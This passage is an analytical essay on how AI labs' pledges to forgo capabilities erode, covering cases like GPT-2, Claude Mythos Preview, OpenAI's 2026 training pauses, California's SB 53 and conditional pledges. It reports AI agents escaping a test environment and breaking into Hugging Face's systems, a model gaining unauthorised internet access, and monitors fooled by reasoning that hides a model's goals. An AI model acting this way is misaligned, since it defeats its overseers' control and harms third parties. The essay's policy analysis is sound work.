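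Some companies have since offered a different kind of pledge, which depends on what their rivals do. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. All of them would act only if the leading companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that others could verify, so a lab gives up nothing until its rivals accept. The proposals did not specify what would start or end a pause.

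### GPT-2

Labs have also held back particular models and features, and these decisions are easier to judge because most had a stated reason and a definite outcome. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs of English, but declined to publish the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a much smaller version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

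By the time it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell University had found that readers rated the full model's text as only slightly more credible than that of the next largest version. These findings addressed the original fear, and OpenAI had always presented the delay as an experiment, so the release was mostly a revision of its earlier judgment. Competition probably contributed, since two graduate students had published their own copy of the full model in August, after which withholding OpenAI's version protected very little.

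Later models were much better at everything OpenAI had feared from GPT-2, yet the company released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. It kept these models on its own servers, where it could filter requests and ban users, which it could not do with a downloadable model. This improved safeguards, though it also gave OpenAI something to sell. The 2019 evidence that few people misused GPT-2 was little help in predicting how people would use much more capable models.

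### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, many of them makers of widely used software. The model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and could write programs to exploit them. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools. It said it did not plan to release this model to everyone, but hoped to release models of the same class once it had better safeguards.

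Anthropic withheld a model because of its hacking ability, though no pledge required it to. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 of the company's policy had removed cyber operations altogether only six weeks earlier. A company can therefore weaken its written commitments and still hold back a model it considers dangerous.

In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds, and later applied similar restrictions to an OpenAI model. By November, a newer version, Fable 5.2, was publicly available.

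Anthropic had made better safeguards a condition of public release, and it did add some. The government's order is a reason to doubt that they were good enough, though officials can object to a model for reasons unrelated to how well its filters work. Rivals had also moved quickly, and OpenAI's models were causing similar alarm within months. Waiting therefore offered less protection, and Anthropic could afford to lose less income. The safeguards probably made the release possible, but competition probably affected how long Anthropic waited.

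### Sexual content

OpenAI could have sold erotic chatbots for years. Its former head of product safety, Steven Adler, wrote in the New York Times in October 2025 that the company discovered in 2021 that many people were using its technology for sexual role-play, and prohibited it. By his account, the worry was less about erotica itself than about vulnerable users becoming intensely attached to a chatbot.

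In May 2024 OpenAI, which had banned erotica, said it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow it in age-appropriate settings. In August 2025 Sam Altman still cited the absence of a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT as an example of putting the world's interests ahead of growth. Two months later he announced that verified adults would be able to generate erotica from December. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive because of mental health concerns and had since reduced the serious problems.

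If true, that would answer the objection, but Adler complained that OpenAI had not published enough evidence for it. Competition had increased that July, when xAI launched a flirtatious animated companion. The underlying capability was years old, so feasibility can't explain the timing.

OpenAI then missed its deadline. Its system for estimating users' ages sometimes mistook minors for adults, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. OpenAI was cutting back on side projects at the time, so ethics may not have been the only reason. Even so, a popular and feasible product stayed off the market when a safeguard it depended on was not good enough. In October 2025, the case would have looked like a broken commitment.

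### Automated AI research was never forbidden

AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress so much that people lose the chance to notice and correct mistakes. Labs have warned for years that such systems are dangerous, and are now openly trying to build them. According to *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026), Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI said in September that it had reached the first goal, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

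No lab appears to have ever refused to automate its research, so doing it now would not be a reversal. In July 2023, OpenAI set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", meaning an AI that would work on keeping other AIs under control. Anthropic listed autonomous AI research among the likely signs of its fourth safety level in 2023, but wrote in the same document that its aim with more capable models was "not to prohibit development" but to make them safe to use.

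The labs did promise to take precautions. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI classed fully automated AI research as a "Critical" capability and said that, on reaching it, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A company that builds an automated researcher by March 2028 will probably have reached that threshold. If OpenAI has the safeguards by then, it can proceed without breaking its pledge. If it loosens the rule shortly before a model reaches the threshold, as Anthropic arguably did with its lower research threshold, that would be much better evidence of erosion than the goal of building an automated researcher.

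Anthropic's remaining threshold has also become more detailed. Version 3.0 applied it to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Since April 2026, the threshold has covered a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress plausibly due to automation. The second test could be hard to apply because a lab that is also hiring and buying computers will struggle to tell how much of a speed-up came from its own AI.

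### Objections that grew with the technology

In 2026 many people inside the labs worried more as their models improved, although Oppenheimer's claim implies that they should have worried less. OpenAI also stopped some of its training.

The first pause came in the summer, after OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Around the same time, OpenAI found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

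OpenAI used the pause to isolate its research computers from the internet and expand its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work being monitored. If a monitor raises an alarm and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to stop the run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that the monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down as it works, which does not always reflect its actual goals. OpenAI said it had designed its training to make models less likely to conceal their goals in this way.

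OpenAI ended the pause and released Astra within weeks. On 20 September it paused again, this time halting all training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October and wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

Both pauses followed a specific containment failure and ended after OpenAI introduced new controls. A pause pledge is supposed to produce conditional objections like these, although the Future of Life Institute had just criticised OpenAI for weakening its pledge. Anthropic, which had made the more famous pledge, said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic had not had the same accident, so its statement is not evidence that it was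 less careful. But a company's published pledge seems to have been a poor guide to which lab would pause first.

Individual researchers went further. In September, on the day OpenAI announced its automated research intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

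David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. He called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

As mentioned earlier, Mills reported in Axios in November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models that were much more powerful than their public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in tests. Mills relied on sources who may be more worried than their colleagues, and did not give the number of employees who held this view.

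Like Hinton, these people objected more strongly because the technology had started to work. Most of them also kept building it. Pachocki and Hubinger objected to the speed of the work and the state of the safeguards, not to the attempt to build very powerful AI. Their objection is narrower than that of the physicists in 1949, who wanted nobody to make the hydrogen bomb. It is also easier to combine with a job at a lab, so people who hold it are more likely to stay.

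### How departures change a company's position

Replacement can happen even when only some of the objectors leave. Suppose 40 of a lab's 100 researchers want to stop training larger models, and 20 of them resign in protest. The lab replaces them, but people who think the work is reckless seldom apply, so only five of the newcomers share the objection. The lab now has 25 objectors instead of 40. An internal survey would show a steep fall in opposition, even though nobody had changed their mind.

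Growth can have a similar effect even if nobody leaves. If the same lab instead hires another 100 people, 20 of whom object, the share of objectors falls from 40 percent to 30 percent, though their number rises to 60. Whether this changes a decision depends on who makes it, since a lab's leaders can ignore a large minority and a few people in the right posts can sometimes stop a project.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly because of disagreements over safety, and founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. Moves like these can make one lab more cautious and another less so without changing the average view in the industry.

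Personnel changes also partly explain why Anthropic rewrote its policy. Karnofsky, who had a leading role in the rewrite, was not at the company when it made its 2023 commitments, as Mowshowitz points out, and he had never put as much weight on a unilateral pause as some of its staff did. His role is therefore weak evidence that anyone abandoned a belief. But personnel changes can't be the whole explanation, because Bowman and Hubinger, who had both been there for years, revised what they expected such policies to achieve.

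Resigning can also set back the objector's cause. Someone who leaves can speak more freely and may draw public attention, as Coxon did, but they can no longer vote against a release, refuse to sign off a safety report or warn colleagues about a model the public doesn't know exists. Robinson led the writing of the documents in which OpenAI tells outsiders how dangerous its models are, and someone with a higher opinion of the company may write the next ones.

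## What makes a commitment to forgo a capability hold

The people who object to a capability may leave, lose the argument or change their minds, so a lab can't rely on their convictions to keep its promises. It needs an arrangement that would still work under managers who regretted those promises.

### Tying one's own hands

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why people might deliberately limit their own options. A promise or threat influences others only if they expect it to be carried out, and one way to convince them is to give up the ability to do anything else. A general who burns the bridge behind his army cannot retreat across it, which gives his enemy good reason to believe he will fight. A commitment is credible in this sense if the person who makes it will later have no better option than keeping it, and other people can see this.

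The philosopher Jon Elster was more interested in people who distrust themselves. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he used the story of Ulysses, or Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens sing without steering onto the rocks. Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast, block their own ears with wax and ignore any later order to release him. Elster called this self-binding, which means acting now to prevent a choice one expects to be tempted by later. The Anthropic employees who told Habryka that the company's policy bound it to the mast were using the same story, but Anthropic could change the policy itself.

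In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster later doubted that the idea of self-binding fits institutions well, because people who write constitutions are mostly restricting others. A lab's founders are in a similar position if other people run the lab by the time the rule matters.

A small addition to the earlier model shows why it matters who can change a rule. Suppose a lab would gain g by doing something it promised not to do. It can break the rule, at a cost of b in fines and lost trust, or it can rewrite the rule first, at a cost of r. Leaving conscience aside, the promise holds only if

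min(b, r) > g

In the earlier model, the lab that gave its moral objection a weight of 60 stood to gain 16 by going ahead. If it would lose 50 by breaking its rule and 5 by rewriting it, the lab will rewrite the rule. It would do the same if the penalty for breaking the rule were ten times larger. A policy therefore binds its author only weakly if the author can rewrite it, and Anthropic's pause pledge ended in roughly this way.

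### A clear line

Schelling thought people find it easiest to keep to a limit that everyone recognises without discussion. "No poison gas" is such a limit, while "only a little gas" leads to arguments about how much, where and against whom. Breaching a clear limit has more serious consequences because observers can agree that a breach has happened.

OpenAI's framework has already led to the kind of dispute that a clear line would prevent. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused the company of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). Both sides may have been sincere, and it is hard to penalise a company for breaking a rule when nobody can establish what the rule required.

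A clear limit can still be set in the wrong place. Scher and colleagues propose an international halt that would ban any training run using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Inspectors could check this number, but as training methods improve, developers get more capable models from the same amount of computing, so a limit that was cautious when governments agreed on it could become too lax. Developers also know exactly how far they can go under a sharp limit.

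### Reasons that will still apply when the thing works

If a lab objects to a capability because it is unreliable, the objection ends when engineers make it reliable. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons rests partly on unreliability, but its objection to mass surveillance does not. A lab can test its reasons by asking whether it would still object to a version that worked perfectly. If it would, publishing that reason makes the rule harder to change, because managers would have to argue publicly against their own stated reason.

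But some honest objections are about reliability. A surgeon who refuses to use an untested device should change their mind once trials show that it works. A lab that presented such an objection as a matter of principle would mislead people, and it would look unprincipled when it later dropped the objection. It would do better to publish its condition for dropping the objection and the evidence that would satisfy that condition.

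A commitment can fail even when the reasons for it don't depend on technical limits. Compton preferred defeat to victory with the hydrogen bomb, but he gave up that view within about three years. Commitments can also hold without good reasons. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons has lasted for decades, although Tucker thinks its stated reasons were false.

### What a breach costs

California's SB 53 attaches legal penalties to breaking safety promises that used to be voluntary. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies its main duties to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework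 must describe how the company sets its danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally.

SB 53 does not specify where a company must set any of these thresholds. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is somewhat stricter about content, as the section quoted by METR shows.

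| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | A voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act |
| Danger thresholds | The company chooses them | The company chooses them, but they must be measurable and include at least one its model has not reached |
| Changing the framework | The company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | The company must send the new version to the EU's AI Office |
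| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act itself |

The European rule about an unreached threshold is useful because it makes companies set their next limit before they have a model that would exceed it. But a company can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and try to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

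*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, published by Public.Law, sets California's penalty for a company that fails to follow its own framework, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A California State Assembly analysis describes the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. OpenAI expected annualised revenue of about $20 billion by the end of 2025. At that rate, a company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and 3% of its annual revenue would be $600 million.

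In the model, SB 53 raises b slightly and barely changes r. A company may loosen its framework and explain why up to 30 days later, and nobody has to accept the explanation. But the law does create a dated public record of the company's reasons, which is the evidence needed to test for erosion.

The Midas Project's second accusation, in September 2026, concerned a much more specific promise. OpenAI had said in its May framework that it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for its major releases since then. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law, and it had assessed the models under a separate internal framework, which, according to Midas, does not cover loss of control.

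A company's safety statements can also expose it to penalties under older laws. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance laws over the July attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it days later. If the case succeeds, companies that give false assurances will risk more than SB 53's $1 million penalty.

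Higher penalties may lead companies to promise less. SB 53 gives a company's lawyers good reason to replace "we will" with "we aim to" throughout its framework. A penalty can also make a breach seem like something a company can pay for. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, studied Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. Those fines were small, so the finding is a better argument against a $1 million cap than against a penalty of 3 percent of turnover.

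### Who is allowed to change the rule

A company can make a rule harder to rewrite by giving someone else a say in it. In 2023 Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and would gain the power to elect a majority of its board. Because they earn nothing from a new product, the trustees should find it easier to reject it.

The trust has two weaknesses as a way of protecting a promise. A large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees choose directors but do not run the company, so they can influence individual policies only indirectly. The trust already existed when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, but this does not prove that it failed, because the trustees may have agreed with the change.

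OpenAI's board had much more direct power in November 2023, when it controlled the company through a non-profit and dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. The board's legal authority to remove him was of little use when the staff could rebuild the company elsewhere.

When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The terms it agreed with them let a safety committee of the non-profit's board halt the release of a model. This is stronger than a policy on a website, because OpenAI made the promise to officials who can take it to court. But it still depends on the committee's members being willing to stop a release that most of the staff and investors want.

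### Checks by outsiders

A penalty deters a company only if someone is likely to notice the breach. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, a company that weighs the odds will treat a penalty of 50 as if it were 5.

In 2023, AI companies made eight commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, used a detailed scoring guide to grade 16 companies on these commitments, based on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

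These scores measure disclosure as much as behaviour. A company that guarded its models well but never described how would also have scored zero, and companies have reasonable security grounds for saying little. The audit is therefore better evidence that the public could not check the promises than that companies broke them.

A promise to publish something is easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR found that twelve of the twenty had done so by December 2025, ten months after the deadline the original signatories had accepted. That 60 percent is disappointing, because a promise to publish a framework is one of the least demanding a safety-minded company could make.

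Outsiders who want to check what happens inside a lab need help from people who work there. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research, which were helping to review the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the employees had "mishandled sensitive information". That may be true, since labs do have secrets worth protecting, but the firings will probably make other staff who deal with auditors more careful about what they say.

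Companies also influence how much checking the law requires. In September 2026, New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts, Axios reported. Later that month, OpenAI signed a voluntary pledge that included independent audits. A company could have legitimate reasons to prefer a voluntary pledge to a legal requirement, such as badly drafted state bills, but it can withdraw from the pledge.

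### Something to use instead

A substitute makes a promise easier to keep because it lowers g, the gain from breaking the promise. Nuclear weapons made it easier to give up biological weapons, and stem cells from adult tissue made it easier to do without cloned embryos. Similarly, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, it could still earn income without a public release by selling the model to people defending software.

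Substitutes can also undermine a limit. Research on mirror-image drugs, for example, might undermine the limit on mirror life. Similarly, a lab that withholds a hacking tool but sells a very good tool for finding security flaws may still help attackers, who also need to find flaws.

### Taking the ability out of the model

A company can quickly change its rules about how a model is used, but it cannot sell an ability that the model doesn't have. The closest an AI company can come to binding itself in advance is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. This matters most for companies that let anyone download their models, because they cannot filter requests or ban users afterwards.

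The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, according to The Next Web. The model's score on a hacking test reportedly fell from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, so it failed about twice as many tasks. But its predecessor had scored only 33 percent, so removing the material undid about a sixth of the improvement.

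Moonshot's model probably kept much of its hacking ability because hacking depends heavily on general skill at programming and reasoning, which Moonshot wanted to keep. To remove more of that ability, Moonshot would probably have had to make the model worse at programming. Moonshot deserves some credit for giving up any performance, but a model that passes 81 percent of a hacking test can still hack.

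Removal may work better where the danger lies in specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of a small model's training data. The model remained poor at the subject even after considerable further training on such text, and its general abilities did not noticeably suffer. However, it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. A better-funded developer could also restore the missing material, and later managers at the lab that filtered it out could include it when training the next model.

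### Binding rivals as well

A promise is easier to keep if competitors have made it too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. In the earlier model, binding a rival lowers q, the chance that the rival will succeed, and so removes one of the main reasons for breaking the promise.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the staff petition of July 2026, asked the American government to help develop the tools for such an agreement. It soon had 1,224 signatures. By Andrew Trask's count, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Trask based the staff totals on the number of people listing each employer on LinkedIn. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition, and Altman said that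 OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios.

A company that helps write a petition asking the government to restrain it may sincerely want to be restrained. It may also like that the petition requires nothing of it until governments act, which they seemed unlikely to do soon. That September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the United States could not stop because China would carry on, Axios reported. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the petition was decent but criticized it for "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz replied that stronger wording would have attracted fewer important signatures, and he is probably right.

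A letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September called on the labs not to wait for Washington and to immediately set up a pacing agreement "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties". Competition law is one obstacle, because it generally forbids rival companies to agree to hold back products. Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised this problem when he signed the petition. Governments could grant an exemption, so the labs may need their help even for a private agreement.

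The agreement the companies signed on 29 September was much looser. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a voluntary four-point plan that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump. It calls for internal controls and independent audits. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had circulated the first draft. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said afterwards that the companies would have to make the commitments "more specific". The plan includes most of the important American rivals, but until its commitments are more specific, it will be hard to tell whether a company has broken them.

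The Paris Call of 9 November, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to build mechanisms for shutting their models down, including during training and internal use. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable discretion. The declaration sets no shared limit on risk. The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies the next day. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta, the United States or China.

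States move even more slowly when they negotiate over weapons. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to produce a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The ban on blinding lasers took less than a year once the Pentagon stopped opposing it, but armies had much less invested in those lasers than they now have in drones.

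### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

A lab that fears being the only one to hold back can make its promise conditional on the others holding back too. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what labs do about safety, recommends this for measures that would be costly and ineffective if one lab took them alone. It recommends that the lab commit to acting if it gets assurance that all other frontier labs will too, and that it explain what assurance it would accept.

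Suppose four labs each promise not to build some capability if enough of the others promise the same. The number of other labs each one requires matters a great deal.

| Lab | Other labs that must also hold back |
|---|---|
| A | At least 1 |
| B | At least 2 |
| C | At least 2 |
| D | All 3 |

If all four sign, every condition is met and they all hold back. If D stays out, A, B and C still have two partners each, so their pledges take effect without it. But if C stays out, D no longer has three partners and is released. That leaves B with only A, so B is released as well, and then A has no partners and is released too. C's refusal ends the agreement even though the other three labs were willing to hold back.

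A lab can safely sign a conditional pledge early, because the pledge has no effect until its condition is met. This addresses the fear of going first, but it doesn't stop a lab that would rather race while the others hold back, since that lab can refuse to sign or can sign and cheat. The labs would therefore need the same inspections as for any other agreement.

A lab can also use a conditional pledge to look responsible without giving anything up. If D knows that one rival will never sign, it can insist that every lab sign, be praised for its pledge and carry on building. Outsiders can judge the pledge by whether its condition is realistic. A lab that requires three named competitors to sign and describes the inspections it would accept has offered much more than one that waits for "the whole world".

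### Joseph Rotblat and the individual's refusal

Even when a lab overrules its staff's objections, they can refuse to do the work. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using a German one. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its attempt. He asked to leave, though the American bomb was closer to working than ever, and was gone before the end of December.

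Historians usually describe Joseph Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, his 1985 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. The reason they gave most often was curiosity about whether the theory would prove right. Although he was recalling conversations from forty years earlier, their answers support Oppenheimer's view that scientists pursue technically appealing work first and argue about its use later. Rotblat himself was an exception. He had joined because he feared Germany would build a bomb, and he left after learning that it had abandoned the effort.

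His departure had no visible effect on the bomb's development. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so they could not follow his example. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences on nuclear disarmament, with which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, so his refusal had more influence after the war than during it.

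Before joining a lab, a researcher could write down what would make them leave. Their objection would also be more effective if colleagues joined it. The OpenAI employees who threatened to resign in November 2023 reversed a board decision within days, and staff who objected to a capability could do the same with resignation letters that take effect only if enough colleagues sign. Talking openly would be easier than it was for Rotblat. SB 53 provides for employees to report serious risks confidentially, and the governments that signed the Paris Call promised secure channels for whistleblowers.

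### The case against binding too tightly

A lab that writes rules for models it hasn't built has to guess which abilities will be dangerous, how to measure them and which safeguards will work. Anthropic's early thresholds proved hard to apply. Biologists decided within a few years that their first safety rules for recombinant DNA had been stricter than the danger required. If those rules had been in a treaty that needed every country's consent to amend, they might have delayed useful medicines for decades.

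An outdated rule can also be too weak. A company may work to comply with a three-year-old threshold while failing to examine a danger that nobody had thought of when the threshold was set. For labs to learn from evidence, they have to be able to change their rules, including in ways that make them money.

But a lab can use the same freedom to weaken a commitment and call the change a revision. One partial answer is to let a company tighten a rule at once but make it wait before loosening one. Commercial and political pressure often comes with a short deadline, such as the three days that Hegseth gave Anthropic. A six-month wait would have outlasted that deadline, though a determined government could have waited too. The delay would also do harm in a real emergency, for example if defenders needed a model that the rule kept from them.

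### Rewriting a vague pledge

Suppose a lab publishes this promise: "We do not currently intend to help political campaigns manipulate voters, and we will keep our approach under review as the technology develops." The lab could start selling such a service tomorrow without breaking the promise, because the promise describes only the lab's present intentions, does not define manipulation, and gives no reason that anyone could later check.

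| Condition | New wording |
|---|---|
| A clear line | We will not sell or run any service that uses personal data about individual voters to write each of them a different political message. |
| A lasting reason | Nobody can challenge a false claim that only one voter sees. More persuasive models make this problem worse. |
| A cost | If we break this rule, we will pay ten times the revenue involved to a named election-monitoring charity, under a contract that it can enforce in court. |
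| Outside verification | An auditor chosen by the charity will inspect our customer records twice a year and publish what it finds. |
| A substitute | Campaigns may use our models to write messages that they publish for everyone to read. |
| Rivals | We will keep this rule whatever our competitors do. Once three of the four companies named below have adopted it, we will also stop supplying advertising platforms that offer such a service. |
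| Changes | We may tighten this rule at any time. To loosen it, we must publish evidence that answers our stated reason, obtain the charity's consent and wait twelve months. |

The new pledge still has gaps. A campaign could ask for a thousand different messages without mentioning voters, then match them to individual voters itself, and an auditor who reads customer records might not notice. The pledge may also be too broad, since it would prevent a candidate from explaining to each family how a tax proposal affects them, which some voters would welcome. The last clause allows the lab to revise this restriction if the evidence supports it.

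The promise is also fairly easy for a lab to make, because political campaigns are a small part of the market for AI. A lab would find the same terms much harder to accept in a pledge to pause training. Paying ten times the revenue from a leading model could bankrupt the company, so its managers might reasonably agree to the audit and the waiting period but insist on a smaller payment.
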